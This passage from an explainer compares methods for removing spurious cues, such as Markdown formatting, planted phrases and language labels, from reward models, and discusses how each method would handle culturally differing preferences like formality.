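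loss = reconstruction error + β × distance from the assumed distribution + λ × dependence between the retained numbers and the cue

The reconstruction error keeps the numbers informative, and the last term removes traces of the cue from the retained group. Ng and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the retained group contains exactly the information in the text that is independent of the cue. Their main assumptions are that the hidden factors fully determine the text and can be recovered from it, and that changing the cue visibly changes the distribution of every factor connected with it.

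In one experiment on CARD, researchers planted the sentence "Yes, you are right." mostly in preferred answers during training, then varied how often it appeared in preferred answers during testing. CARD's worst accuracy across the tests was 63%, against 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. In another experiment, product reviews that mentioned colour were always positive in training, and those that mentioned size were always negative. The worst accuracies were 60% for CARD and 31% for the ordinary model. The planted cues reduced CARD's accuracy much less than the ordinary model's, but 60% is modest for a choice between two answers. The experiments used small, old language models, BERT and GPT-2.

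The independence condition causes a serious problem for cultural preferences. Suppose a developer names the language of the answer as the cue. Chinese answers in the data often say that tipping is demeaning, while Spanish answers rarely do because they mostly describe other countries. The claim about tipping then depends statistically on the language, so under the guarantee the method would discard it along with the cue. To avoid this, the training data would need equal numbers of Chinese and Spanish answers about each custom, for instance through translation.

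A second theorem, about factors that all labellers share, applies when nobody can name the cue. It also requires each labeller's reward to be a weighted sum of the hidden factors, with weights that vary enough between people. On text, Ng and colleagues test only the version with a known cue.

The choice of labellers determines what the second version keeps. If Japanese labellers take formality into account and American labellers don't, the method discards formality because it isn't common to all of them. Using only Japanese labellers would keep formality, but also any bias they all share. The condition that every labeller uses every intended factor is reasonable within a group that agrees on its criteria, but across cultures it fails for the criteria on which they differ.

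*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) targets a reward model's preference for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. The method edits the model's internal activity while it scores an answer, without changing its parameters. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split a representation into features, only a few of which are active at a time.

They first had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. For each feature, they calculated the average difference in activity within the pairs and the spread of those differences, put both on a scale from 0 to 1, and divided the average by the spread. A feature with an average difference of 0.6 and a spread of 0.2 scores 3, while one with 0.9 and 0.9 scores only 1 because its reaction is less consistent. They then set the ten highest-scoring features to zero and converted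 the result back into the model's ordinary representation.

Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, which pair a plain correct answer with an elaborate wrong one, while overall performance stayed about the same. Most of the formatting features were in the first few layers, which process local patterns in the text, and they carried over between reward models. Results from a Gemma-based reward model and from a test with a different stylistic cue gave further support.

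As a side effect of the technique, converting a representation into features and back changed the reward score by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer, even when no features were suppressed. This could reverse a close ranking between two answers to the same question if their scores shift by different amounts.

Markdown is also easier to suppress than an explicit cultural label. Sun and colleagues apply their edit to both the question and the answer, so using it to suppress features for the word "Chinese" might stop the reward model from detecting which country the question is about. Restricting the edit to the answer would help when the question names one country, but it would still fail for the traveller who asks about both China and the United States.

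Deleting a cue also doesn't teach a reward model about customs. If the model can't recognise the relevant custom, its scores will become arbitrary or depend on another cue. Think-as-Locals can teach customs through its labelled pairs, and Crome can pass on what its language model has learned about them, including any errors.

### When the suppressed cue is a real criterion

How a training method can go wrong depends on what it needs in advance. Suppose a developer wants one reward model for Japanese users, who count a formal tone as a reason to prefer an answer, and American users, who don't.

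| Method | What the developer must have | Likely effect on formality |
|---|---|---|
| Think-as-Locals | Correct verdicts on answers from each culture | The judge can apply it to Japanese questions only, provided that the training verdicts reflect it |
| Crome | A language model that can name and edit the intended attributes | It survives if the language model names it for Japanese questions; otherwise the ties weaken it for everyone |
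| RRM | Ordinary preference pairs | The original pairs may preserve it, but the re-paired ones treat a formal answer to another question as worthless |
| CARD, cue named | A label for the cue on every example | It disappears for both groups, along with anything statistically related to it |
| CARD, cue unknown | Labellers who share every intended criterion and no bias | It disappears if both groups supply labels |
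| SteerRM | Pairs that differ only in the cue, and a suitable autoencoder | It disappears while the edit is active |

Crome's tied pairs treat a formal answer and an informal one as equal when both are paired with an unrelated question. This is right for American users, but some Japanese readers might still prefer the formal answer, because a useless answer can also be rude. The tie is correct only if an answer's other qualities have no value when it doesn't address the question, which is more plausible for length than for courtesy.

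SteerRM has a practical advantage because the developer can switch its edit off for Japanese users without retraining the reward model. CARD and Crome make their changes during training, so undoing them means training the model again. Think-as-Locals is the only one of these methods designed to change its criteria with the culture of the question. However, a judge told to think like a Japanese person may apply a stereotype of Japanese politeness to a user who wants a blunt answer.

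SCPO trains a separate reward model for each country, which avoids choosing one treatment of formality for everybody but needs preference data from each country. RewardExplainer's debiasing step, like the methods in the table, still requires that choice, because formal wording was on its list of suspected biases.

A developer can reasonably suppress cues such as Markdown in an answer about tipping and check afterwards. For tone, language and cultural labels, the human comparisons described earlier should come before any suppression. If groups of users disagree about a cue, the reward model needs information about whom it is scoring for, and training it to ignore the cue would remove a difference it should represent.
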